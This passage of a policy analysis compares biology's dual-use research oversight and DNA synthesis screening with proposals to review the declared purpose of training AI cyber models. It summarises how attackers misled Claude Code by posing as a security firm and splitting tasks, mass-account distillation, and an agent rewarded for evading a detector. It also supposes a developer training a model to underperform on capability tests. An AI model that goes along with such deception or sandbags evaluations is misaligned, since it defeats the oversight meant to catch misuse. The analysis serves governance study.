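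Nationality is hard to establish even when users are honest. Greenberg Traurig notes that many requests come from software, such as a sales platform or a programming tool, that calls the model on an employee's behalf. Anthropic would see the company's account, and the company would have to know the citizenship of every employee and contractor whose work might trigger a request. Approving 100 organisations is a far smaller job than sorting by nationality the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had made Fable 5 available. The eventual settlement reflected this difference, as the government accepted better safeguards for the public model and kept a list of approved users for the less restricted one.

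### How the wrong users got in

The best-documented intrusion campaign run through an AI company's accounts came before these programmes. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions, and that a small number of the break-ins succeeded. The company had noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating, closing accounts as it found them.

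GTG-1002's operators told the model that they worked for a genuine security company and were testing defences, and they gave it the work in pieces that looked harmless. The model could not check their story. Stricter checks on Red Team Access would not prevent this method, because the group used an ordinary model without special access. The checks could still hinder a front company that applied for Red Team Access, since Anthropic would now ask it for evidence that it might struggle to produce.

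Developers can also use false accounts to collect training data for other models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They had allegedly used distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another on the answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, or fewer than 700 per account on average. A busy programmer might reach that number alone, so a reviewer who looked at one account at a time could easily have missed the pattern. One network that resold access had run more than 20,000 accounts at once.

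Some of the attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026 also relied on illegal resale. An identity check at sign-up verifies only the reseller, or whoever let the reseller use their name. The trusted access programmes have measures meant to make their accounts hard to pass on. OpenAI's individual members need a physical key to sign in. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys, the long passwords that software uses to reach a model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. It will stop allowing API keys on that tier from 15 December. These measures protect only the verified accounts, so an attacker who needs only the public model can still buy an ordinary account.

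### What the checks achieve

Identity checks make misuse harder and riskier even when they fail to prevent it. To get Red Team Access, an attacker would have to build or steal a professional history, and an employee of a real firm who abused the access would risk their job and the firm's approval. OpenAI attaches an organisation's answers and attestations to the legal terms of its access, so lying on the form can have consequences later. The number of attackers deterred is hard to measure because those who never apply leave no record.

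After an attack, investigators can use the records of those who do apply. They can start with a name, a payment and a device, and if the company has kept the requests, they can see what the attacker tried and warn the victims. Anthropic did this for GTG-1002, although it had not verified the group's identity at the start, and said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It now requires most Fable customers to accept 30 days of data retention, partly to study jailbreaks. A false identity makes an attacker harder to trace, but investigators may still be able to link accounts under different names through a shared payment method or pattern of use.

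Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a participant's permissions at any time, and the June shutdown showed how quickly every customer can lose access to a closed model. But Anthropic can cut off access only to its own service. If a customer has already trained a model on Claude's answers, closing the account stops further copying but doesn't remove the abilities the new model gained.

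## How biology reviews research that could be misused

The review that American biologists go through when they apply for government money takes place before the work begins, unlike AI companies' checks on their customers. Reviewers use a description of the planned experiments to consider which organism the scientists will use, what the work could do to it, and how someone might misuse the result. Their main category is dual-use research of concern, which GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) defines as research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that somebody could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, safety or national security. Officials have rewritten the procedure several times because some critics thought it missed dangerous experiments and others thought it held up safe ones.

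### Seven experiments and a bird-flu virus

The procedure goes back to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink report after its committee's chair, Gerald Fink. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began. These would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, make it spread more easily, change the species it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. Only the last comes close to describing a purpose, and a vaccine researcher could have good reasons to do any of the others.

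The National Research Council's Fink report proposed that Institutional Biosafety Committees review research that could be misused. About 400 American institutions already had such a committee to oversee experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The Council decided against identifying and banning whole areas of research, and wanted scientists and government agencies to keep each other informed of possible problems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the report left decisions about publication to the scientific community and proposed a new national body above the local committees.

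That body became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). It could make recommendations but could not approve or forbid research, and one of its early products was a proposed framework for overseeing dual-use research. A difficult case came in 2011, when two research teams announced that they had altered the bird-flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. Natural H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not spread efficiently between them.

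The teams wanted to identify the mutations that mattered so that health officials could watch for them in wild strains. But the same knowledge might help someone build a pandemic virus, and the altered virus could escape from a laboratory. In December 2011 the NSABB advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It supported publication in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared that year. Researchers working on H5N1 had meanwhile paused their work voluntarily, and they resumed in January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

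The US government had no policy on dual-use research when it funded this work. By the time the NSABB saw the results, the virus existed and the board could only advise on what the journals should print.

### One proposal, step by step

The first federal policy on dual-use research of concern, issued in March 2012, required government agencies to review the research they funded. A second, issued in September 2014, gave duties to universities and other institutions and took effect a year later. A hypothetical 2018 project illustrates how the two policies worked together.

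A university virologist wants to know how easily a dangerous strain of bird flu could become resistant to a widely used antiviral drug, so that doctors can recognise resistance early. She plans to grow the virus in the presence of the drug. She first checks a list of 15 pathogens and toxins, which includes Ebola and highly pathogenic bird flu. Because her virus is listed, she has to continue with the review. A colleague working on an unlisted organism could stop at this point.

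She then checks her experiment against a list of seven effects, similar to the Fink committee's list. The effects are making the agent more harmful, weakening immunity to it or a vaccine against it, making it resist treatment or escape detection, making it hardier or easier to spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making a population more susceptible to it, and re-creating an agent that no longer exists. Her experiment is expected to produce resistance to treatment, so she must tell her institution, however good her reasons. She would also have to tell it if resistance were only a foreseeable side effect of an experiment with another aim.

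The institution passes the project to a review committee, which considers whether somebody could directly misapply the result to cause serious harm. A project can match both lists without meeting this test. The Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research* reported that federal officials had checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 agents shortly before the 2014 policy came out, and found that only a handful met the criteria for special attention.

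If the committee decides that the bird-flu project is of concern, it works out a risk mitigation plan with the virologist. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) lists what such plans can contain: changes to the design or conduct of the research, extra safety or security measures, and experiments to test whether existing medical countermeasures still work. The committee might have her use a weakened strain, limit who can open the freezer, and warn the funder before she publishes the mutations.

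The funding agency then reviews the plan and can approve it, demand changes or withhold the money. It can write the safeguards into the grant and follow the work through progress reports. The virologist also remains responsible, because an experiment can turn out differently from its description. When he presented the 2014 policy, Andrew Hebbeler, a White House science official, gave this as a reason for involving scientists and their institutions.

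Reviewers consider the purpose of an experiment mostly as a possible benefit to weigh against the risk. They don't have to accuse a virologist of bad intentions or find out whether she has any. But they must predict what her experiment will produce, which is difficult when even she doesn't know and is doing the experiment for that reason.

### The funding pause and a second review

In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory. A few weeks later, government researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. Both accidents added to the worry that the H5N1 papers had caused, although neither involved an altered virus. That autumn the government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes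 of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects.

The NSABB spent part of the pause studying gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. It concluded in 2016 that only a small subset was risky enough to need additional review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a framework for that subset in 2017, and the pause ended.

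The framework covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A pathogen had pandemic potential if it was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if someone had increased its ability to spread or cause disease. The framework excluded strains found in nature, however dangerous, as well as disease surveillance and vaccine production.

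A funding agency had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen to a group of specialists from across HHS. The group applied eight conditions:

- Independent experts had found the science sound.
- The pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justified the risks.
- No safer method would answer the question equally well.
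- The scientists and their institution could do the work safely and respond to an accident.
- They would communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding allowed continued oversight.
- The research was ethically justifiable.

The group then made a recommendation, which the funding agency was free to reject.

NIH would probably not have referred the virologist's project, since drug resistance does not by itself make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. If she had also proposed adapting the resistant strain to spread through the air between ferrets, NIH should have referred it.

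### What federal reviewers changed

GAO reports that by July 2025, NIH had referred four projects to the HHS group and no other agency had referred any. The researchers made three of the projects acceptable by changing them or removing parts, and the fourth received no money. For two of the four, the group recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but agreed with the researchers that no safer method would answer their questions.

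The group found one of the changed projects, on influenza, acceptable with extra safeguards. The researchers then revised the proposal to use methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen, and NIH funded that version.

Far more research fell under the dual-use policies. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. The public does not know how often reviewers changed or stopped one of these, because HHS agencies sent their results to the White House without publishing them. The Food and Drug Administration, which also funds and conducts some research on pathogens, told GAO it had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks.

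The four referrals don't include projects that scientists changed earlier. The NIH institute for infectious diseases lets applicants modify or drop the part of a proposal that would need the higher review, and some scientists may never have written a risky proposal. The number could equally be low because some projects that needed review were never referred. GAO could not rule that out in 2023, because HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. NIH officials considered the criteria clear enough, but the infectious-disease institute had written its own guidance, which told staff to refer a proposal when in doubt.

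GAO also complained that HHS did not disclose who sat in the review group or how the group applied the eight conditions, so GAO could not judge whether it had the right expertise. HHS officials answered that agency staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that publishing details of a review might reveal a scientist's unpublished ideas. GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase and publish whatever was not sensitive. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

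### The case that review was too narrow

The list of 15 agents left out some obvious candidates, including the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government stopped funding some experiments with both a month later. Rebecca Moritz, whose university was already looking at dual-use research more broadly, told the Associated Press (2014) that she expected the policy to expand.

The 2017 framework had no list, but its definition had a similar effect. The NSABB (2023) warned that focusing on pathogens that are both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could cause reviewers to overlook relevant research. A scientist might start with a virus that spreads easily but is mild, or one that is deadly but hardly spreads, and strengthen the weaker trait.

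In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy to replace the earlier ones. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would have put more experiments through special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

Privately funded research was a larger gap. These policies were conditions of federal funding, so they did not cover a company that took none. In 2016, the NSABB had recommended oversight regardless of who funded the research, but the 2024 policy did not go that far. The government would not directly regulate private research, but institutions that received any federal money for life science were to apply similar oversight to their privately funded work (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

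One older programme, which controls materials, does reach private laboratories. Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a "select agent", such as Ebola virus, generally has to register with the government, which can inspect the laboratory. HHS officials told GAO that adding the virus that causes COVID-19 to the list of select agents would have burdened the clinics that were diagnosing and treating patients. HHS can lift the requirements in an emergency, but by law for at most 60 days.

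Most of these reviews also happen before the research begins, and a scientist can later post the results online without anyone examining them for possible misuse. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure what appears on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before a journal has accepted them. They collected 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents and related terms. They found 2,361 matching papers and gave the 1,000 most recent to the language model GPT-4.1.

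The model scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine concerned dual-use research, three pandemic pathogens, and five, which Sharma and colleagues devised, sensitive technical detail. They repeated the scoring three times with the criteria in different orders and flagged the 232 papers whose average score on any criterion reached 3. If the same share held for the rest of the 2,361, about 550 papers would be flagged, or 1 percent of the whole collection.

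The pipeline could at least distinguish the selected papers from unrelated ones. The 1,000 selected papers received an average score of 1.16, compared with 0.02 for 500 biology papers that the keyword search had rejected. But a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the selected papers an average of only 0.19. GPT-4.1's repeated ratings were also inconsistent. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, none of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, the usual requirement for reliable conclusions, and nine fell below 0.67, the minimum for exploratory work. Some categories have different names in the results and the appendix, so the totals are safer to use than the figures for individual categories. Experts did not check the flags on a large scale.

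A flag is also weak evidence of what the scientists did. The instructions for GPT-4.1 included a sample answer that gave one study a 3 for enhancement, enough for a flag, though the study's title describes only a comparison of how existing H5N1 strains spread among hamsters. The 2017 framework excluded naturally occurring strains, so much of what GPT-4.1 flagged may never have needed special review. The GPT-4.1 study shows that papers on sensitive subjects are published openly and that a cheap automated search can find them, but an expert would still have to decide which ones matter. Sharma and colleagues suggest using such tools to choose which submissions a committee reads first.

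### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. According to the University of Maine's summary of a June notice, NIH suspended such projects, terminated those that foreign organisations were carrying out in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and told everyone with NIH funding to review their current work.

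The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later and is dated 20 July. It keeps almost the same seven effects but drops the list of agents, so it can apply to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm. It also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

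The policy bans federal funding for an experiment that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven effects and could have significant negative consequences for society. The word "seeks" covers purpose, and the rest of the phrase covers results the scientist did not want. Research that merely could have such a result may go ahead if a new independent body finds that it falls outside the ban. The 2017 group could accept a risky experiment because of its benefits, but the new body's main task is to prevent dangerous experiments. Under a footnote, reviewers must still weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

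Under this policy, the virologist would have to state in writing whether her bird-flu proposal meets either definition. She and her institution's committee would assess its risks and benefits before she applied, and a designated official would certify that the application was truthful. If NIH wanted to fund the work, she would submit a full assessment and a plan to prevent the banned result. The independent body would normally have 90 days to make its recommendation. Her original design would probably fail the review, because she intends to make a dangerous virus resistant to treatment. She might instead study resistant samples that others had already collected from birds or patients.

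If the work unexpectedly met the definition of dangerous research after approval, she would have to stop at once and notify her institution and the funder within 24 hours. If she failed to recognise and report this, she and the university could both lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to the government's decision to pay, using terms from the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a false declaration could have legal consequences beyond the loss of a grant.

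The review body may also audit up to 25 percent of negative declarations each year, in which scientists say their research raises no such concern. Without these audits, the government would mainly examine projects that scientists had volunteered for review.

The policy also answers part of GAO's complaint about vague wording. Research has the potential for a listed effect if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect that effect "with a non-trivial likelihood". An effect that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The policy gives no such definition for "substantial risk", the phrase that determines what the government will refuse to fund.

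The policy exempts research done purely on computers unless it involves a foreign organisation or person on the government's list of concern. If a scientist uses a computer to design a microbe and then proposes to make it, the policy applies to the proposal.

The policy still covers privately funded research only in part. Institutions that take any federal life-science funding must now check all their life-science research against the definitions and report each year any privately funded work that meets them. The policy only strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to do the same, and warns that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility. It says that stopping dangerous research everywhere in the country would require new law. The U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a Senate committee approved in September 2025, would set up a Life Sciences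 Research Security Board, but the board's job would be to review federal funding.

No one can yet judge how well the new system works. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to institutions, kept the affected projects on hold until the review body existed and the agencies had issued detailed guidance. The policy's deadlines for these were 18 October and 17 November. Neither the review body nor the guidance appears to have been announced by early December.

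### The cost to harmless research

Delay is the best-documented drawback of these reviews. The 2014 pause covered two bird-flu projects that had received their awards in 2013. The HHS group did not review them until 2018, when it approved them to continue, so they waited more than three years for permission. The review may still have been worthwhile, since a virus of this type could do enormous damage if it escaped, but harmless projects could wait just as long.

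The 2025 suspension affected a different mix of research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the new policy, reports that the suspension halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Broad definitions may catch so much tuberculosis research because drug resistance is a central problem in the field. Some of the other halted projects were on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

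Universities also spend effort on projects that turn out to be harmless. Moritz said in 2014, when the list had only 15 agents, that working out which projects met the criteria "can be a lot more work". The 2026 policy requires a written declaration for every federally funded life-science proposal, including those from scientists who have never worked with a dangerous microbe. NIH is trying to reduce paperwork elsewhere. The draft biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biological hazards but remove some requirements for low-risk work.

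ASM, the main professional society for American microbiologists, objects to the banned categories as well as the paperwork. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes its warning that the categories are broad enough to impede the country's response to future outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it.

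Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends partly on what the restricted experiments would have achieved, which specialists disagree about. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One of the others argued that companies develop vaccines and treatments in response to diseases found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear in nature.

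The danger is equally hard to measure. GAO found no outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitely come from this research, though some of the literature raised the possibility that COVID-19 had. One of the eight experts considered that origin proven beyond a reasonable doubt, another thought it possible, and the other six named no outbreak caused by the research. Reviewers who refuse an experiment therefore usually cannot find out whether they prevented a disaster or lost a useful result.

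## What biology's experience offers for AI training

Gene synthesis screening is the closest existing model for a scheme that would examine both an AI developer and what the developer is training. Companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the ordered sequence. Because the order specifies exactly what the company will make, the company is in a stronger position than grant reviewers, who read a description of an experiment and have to trust the scientist to follow it.

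### Checking the customer and the sequence

A laboratory that needs a gene can enter its sequence on a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. The sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, each standing for one nucleotide, a building block of DNA. Scientists can now assemble pieces of DNA bought this way into the complete genome of a bacterium or virus, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on *Science*'s reporting. Someone who could not steal a dangerous virus might therefore try to buy its genome in pieces.

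Before making anything, the supplier uses software to compare the order with sequences of concern, stretches of DNA from dangerous pathogens or toxins. Comparing letters is not enough, because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so each of the two strands can be read in three ways, depending on the starting point. In its guide to the 2024 US rules, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security tells suppliers to check all six readings.

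The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and considers whether they have a legitimate use for the order. This matters most when the software flags an order. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and the supplier can fill its order while refusing the same order from an unknown customer. The sequence check catches customers who look respectable, such as a rogue employee or a thief using a university's account.

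A customer can order short pieces that look harmless separately but can be joined into a sequence of concern. From October 2026, the 2024 rules would have had suppliers check for such pieces across a customer's orders over time. A supplier can do this only if it knows which orders came from the same customer, so the sequence check depends on the identity check. Neither check works well against someone who spreads the pieces among several suppliers, a weakness that Kevin Esvelt of MIT also sees in the current rules.

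The software must also recognise disguised dangerous sequences, because AI tools can redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four recently updated screening programs against fragments of such proteins. Two detected the fragments reliably without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two.

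### From voluntary guidance to tested suppliers

American officials took well over a decade to move from advice to enforceable conditions. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) was a draft meant to stop people with ill intent from exploiting commercial DNA synthesis. The final version, which suppliers could ignore, followed in 2010. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes it as the first comprehensive federal guidance on the subject.

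In April 2024 the White House science office (OSTP) announced in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that federal agencies would require the researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework's screening practices. Suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In a May 2025 order on biological research, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

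NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new requirements, which take full effect in October 2027. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has tested. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and stage mock attacks on the software and the suppliers. The software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. The penalties resemble those in the July research policy, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

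The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that approved software has authorised, apart from limited offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that many older machines remain in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy these machines back, but doesn't require them to.

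Private buyers are a larger gap. NTI notes that a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. ARI had already asked for a law in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), because much commercial synthesis falls outside federal funding. Support for a legal requirement is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of the major AI laboratories and many of their critics agree on it.

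An AI scheme could copy the division of labour, with an identity check on the developer, a check on the training, and a government body that tests the checkers. The link between the order and the product would be harder to copy. The supplier makes the molecule from the same file that the software screened, so a customer who submits a false sequence receives the wrong molecule, whereas a developer who submits a false training declaration still gets the model it wanted. To get similar assurance, an examiner would have to inspect the data and training environments themselves, which a cloud customer can encrypt. A lock on AI chips like the one on benchtop synthesisers would have to tie each approval to particular data, because the computing alone does not show what a run is for.

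### Proposals for AI and hacking tools

Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme for reviewing the declared purpose of training a model for cyber work. Arguments for and against such a scheme therefore have to be based on rules, studies and incidents from neighbouring fields, and on a few proposals that contain parts of the idea.

In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) apply biology's category of dual-use research of concern to AI systems that stage authorised attacks. They suggest that, before researchers publish a new security model, a review board consider how it might spread to attackers. They say researchers should not openly publish a model that can sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, and should test it only in isolation. They also want journals and conferences to require a dual-use assessment with each submission.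 It would compare how much the work helps defenders and attackers, describe the safeguards, and consider how easily others could deploy the work and whether its release is reversible.

These reviews would come after training. Happe also helped to train the $121 model that takes over Linux machines, and a board meeting before publication would have seen that project only once the model existed. For companies that build models with offensive cyber capabilities, Happe and colleagues recommend something closer to today's trusted access programmes. They say these companies should keep the weights closed, verify customers thoroughly and be open about their training data.

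In *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) call for an internal board with power to approve experimental designs and halt the work, similar to the boards that review research on human subjects. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to attack simulations of a chemical plant and a water-treatment works. The agent earned rewards for disrupting the plant without setting off an attack detector, and they then retrained the detector on the attacks it had found. They want the board because the agent could become a weapon. They also want a tamper-proof log of the agent's training and fixed limits on what it may target.

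A saboteur could write the same reward. To recognise the defensive purpose, the board would have to look at the rest of the project and see that it used the attacks to train a detector. This is a reason to review the whole project instead of searching its training code for alarming instructions. But an internal board offers no protection against an organisation that wants to hide its purpose, since the organisation would be reviewing itself. Malikussaid and Sutiyo also do not say what would count as an unacceptable risk.

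Under a reporting scheme proposed in the United States in June 2024, a developer or outside researcher who discovered that a model could, for instance, exploit software flaws automatically would tell a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies that could prepare defences before the public learned of the capability. Security researchers already report software flaws privately in a similar way, so that the software's maker can fix a flaw before the public learns of it. The scheme could give defenders a head start on a general model that became dangerous by accident, but it would not require anyone to ask permission before training.

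In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) present the strongest challenge to reviewing purpose. They want controls to depend on what an AI system can do, because intent is hard to prove and proof may come too late to prevent harm. They would count a system that can generate exploits for unknown flaws as weaponised "regardless of the developer's stated intent". They propose that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, design regularly updated tests and run them in a secure computing facility. The cyber tests would measure how quickly and how often a model produces working exploits. Companies with large private datasets meant for training AI would have to provide a representative sample, so evaluators could check whether access to the data made dangerous models easier to build.

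A developer can't pass this kind of test by giving a persuasive explanation, although it could train a model to underperform on it. But the definition, like the AI companies' own capability thresholds, does not distinguish defenders from extortionists. Somebody still has to decide who may build and keep such a model, and purpose is relevant to that decision.

The definition's boundary is also unclear. It includes systems that become harmful after "low-resource modifications" and excludes those that need substantial retraining. If the 13 hours of retraining that produced the Linux model count as a low-resource modification, the definition might cover many ordinary open-weight models before anyone has retrained them for attack.

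### Differences that a good design could overcome

Software has no equivalent of biology's old list of 15 agents, but this matters less now that the 2026 biology policy relies on seven effects instead. A cyber policy might similarly cover training that is likely to produce a model that exploits unknown flaws, moves through a network without human direction, evades detection or disrupts industrial equipment.

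The harder problem is that many legitimate projects would match the screening criteria. In biology, only a handful of the projects officials checked raised serious concern. A large share of security projects involve finding or exploiting flaws, so reviewers would need a strict second test, such as whether someone could directly misuse the model to cause serious harm.

Governments have already had trouble writing such a rule for software. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their control list. Happe and colleagues write that the wording hindered routine work, such as sharing news of a flaw across borders or paying foreign researchers to find one. After researchers and major companies protested, the United States declined to adopt the original wording, and the members narrowed it. Happe and colleagues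 want any new rules to define their targets narrowly, exempt research explicitly and be drafted with security specialists.

A precise list of what triggers a review helps honest developers, but it also tells dishonest ones what to leave out of their declarations. DNA suppliers face the same conflict. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) recommends rules that leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily tell which supplier might let an order through. An AI regulator could publish the broad effects that trigger a review and keep the detailed tests secret, but this would make it harder for developers to challenge a refusal.

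A second difference is that biology's reviewers have leverage because they can withhold grants, whereas the leading AI companies raise their own money. A law could require these companies to submit declarations, and a government could also make review a condition of buying their models. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American market-access rules could spread DNA screening abroad without a treaty, because suppliers would have an economic incentive to comply. The same incentive might bring foreign AI developers into a training review, but it would not affect a criminal group that sells nothing openly and never applies for a contract.

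Reviews would also have to be much faster. The 2026 biology policy normally allows 90 days for a review, which is more than 160 times as long as it took to train the Linux model. Developers often adjust their data and rewards between runs, so a separate review of each run would be out of date before the review was finished.

Regulators could instead approve a project within stated limits, such as which kinds of system the model may practise on and how much autonomy it should acquire. The developer would submit a new declaration before going beyond them. Biology's rule that scientists must stop work and report unexpected results within a day would carry over fairly well. To handle volume, software could check every declaration and people could review the flagged ones, as happens with gene synthesis orders.

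### Differences that defeat the review

DNA screening works because most customers need something physical from a supplier. A person who has downloaded a model's weights and owns a suitable server needs nothing more from a supplier. Happe and colleagues contrast the high cost of setting up a biological laboratory with the minimal cost of spreading an existing language model. A virus also copies itself, but growing one takes a laboratory and some skill. Gronvall's worry about old benchtop machines would apply in AI to every suitable chip already sold, and four such chips were enough for the Linux model.

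Because of this difference, purpose screening cannot work for private retraining of open-weight models. The reviewer would not know that the project existed, and a developer with criminal aims would have no reason to volunteer it, however the declaration was worded. But a regulator can reach very large training runs by attaching a requirement to the rental of the chips. Where early review is possible, copying makes it more valuable, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a laboratory can destroy a dangerous strain before it leaves the building.

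The last difference is that a biology experiment usually has a narrower aim than the training of a general AI model. A virologist who grows bird flu in the presence of a drug is using one virus and one treatment to answer a specific question, so reviewers can ask what her experiment is likely to produce. A company training a general model wants to improve it at many things at once, and the model may become better at cyberattack as a result. Biology's 2026 funding ban covers dangerous effects even when the scientist doesn't want them. A similar ban on AI training could stop nearly every new flagship model, including those whose developers had no interest in hacking.

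The boundary can also move after a review. Happe and colleagues imagine a harness for authorised attacks whose safeguards work well until a user connects a stronger model, which gets around them. The unchanged harness can then do things its maker could not reasonably have foreseen. A board that approved the harness with the original model would have learned little about the new combination.

A review of purpose, then, cannot replace tests of what a general model can do. It is better suited to narrower projects, such as OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6-Cyber, because the developer chose the dangerous skill and could have declared it before training.

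## Reviewing the declared objective

In everyday language, the objective of a training run is the reason for the project, such as helping hospitals find flaws in their software before criminals do. The term also has a technical meaning in machine learning, where it is the score that training is meant to raise, such as the share of attempts in which the model takes control of a test computer. A training declaration would have to state both, because a hospital's supplier and an extortion gang could train on the same score for different reasons.

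### What the developer would write down

Suppose a company wants to train a model to carry out authorised attacks on hospital networks. It would declare that purpose and name the model it is starting from. It would also describe the skill it wants to add, the kinds of system the model will practise on, and what earns a high score. The company might award points for reaching a mock patient database and deduct points for accessing any machine not on an agreed list. The examiner would also need to know how long the finished model should work without a person checking it, who will be able to use it, and whether the weights will leave the company.

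As in biology, the company would also have to declare foreseeable side effects. The virologist had to report drug resistance even if she foresaw it only as a side effect of her experiment. The company would have to disclose that a model able to break into hospitals can probably break into banks. Finally, it would list the tests it plans to run and the score at which it would stop and return to the examiner.

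Examiners should push for entries that they can check afterwards, such as a statement that the model will practise only on 40 named programs, or never on industrial equipment. "Improving the model's security skills" is true of almost any project in the field, so nobody could later show that the statement was false.

### What European law already requires

The European Union requires something close to a training declaration from providers, the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market. Under *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, a provider's technical file must cover the tasks it intends the model to perform, its main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The provider must also give the type, origin and amount of the training data, how it obtained and selected them, and how much computing the training took.

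The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The provider of such a model must also describe its testing methods and results, any fine-tuning, and any testing in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave.

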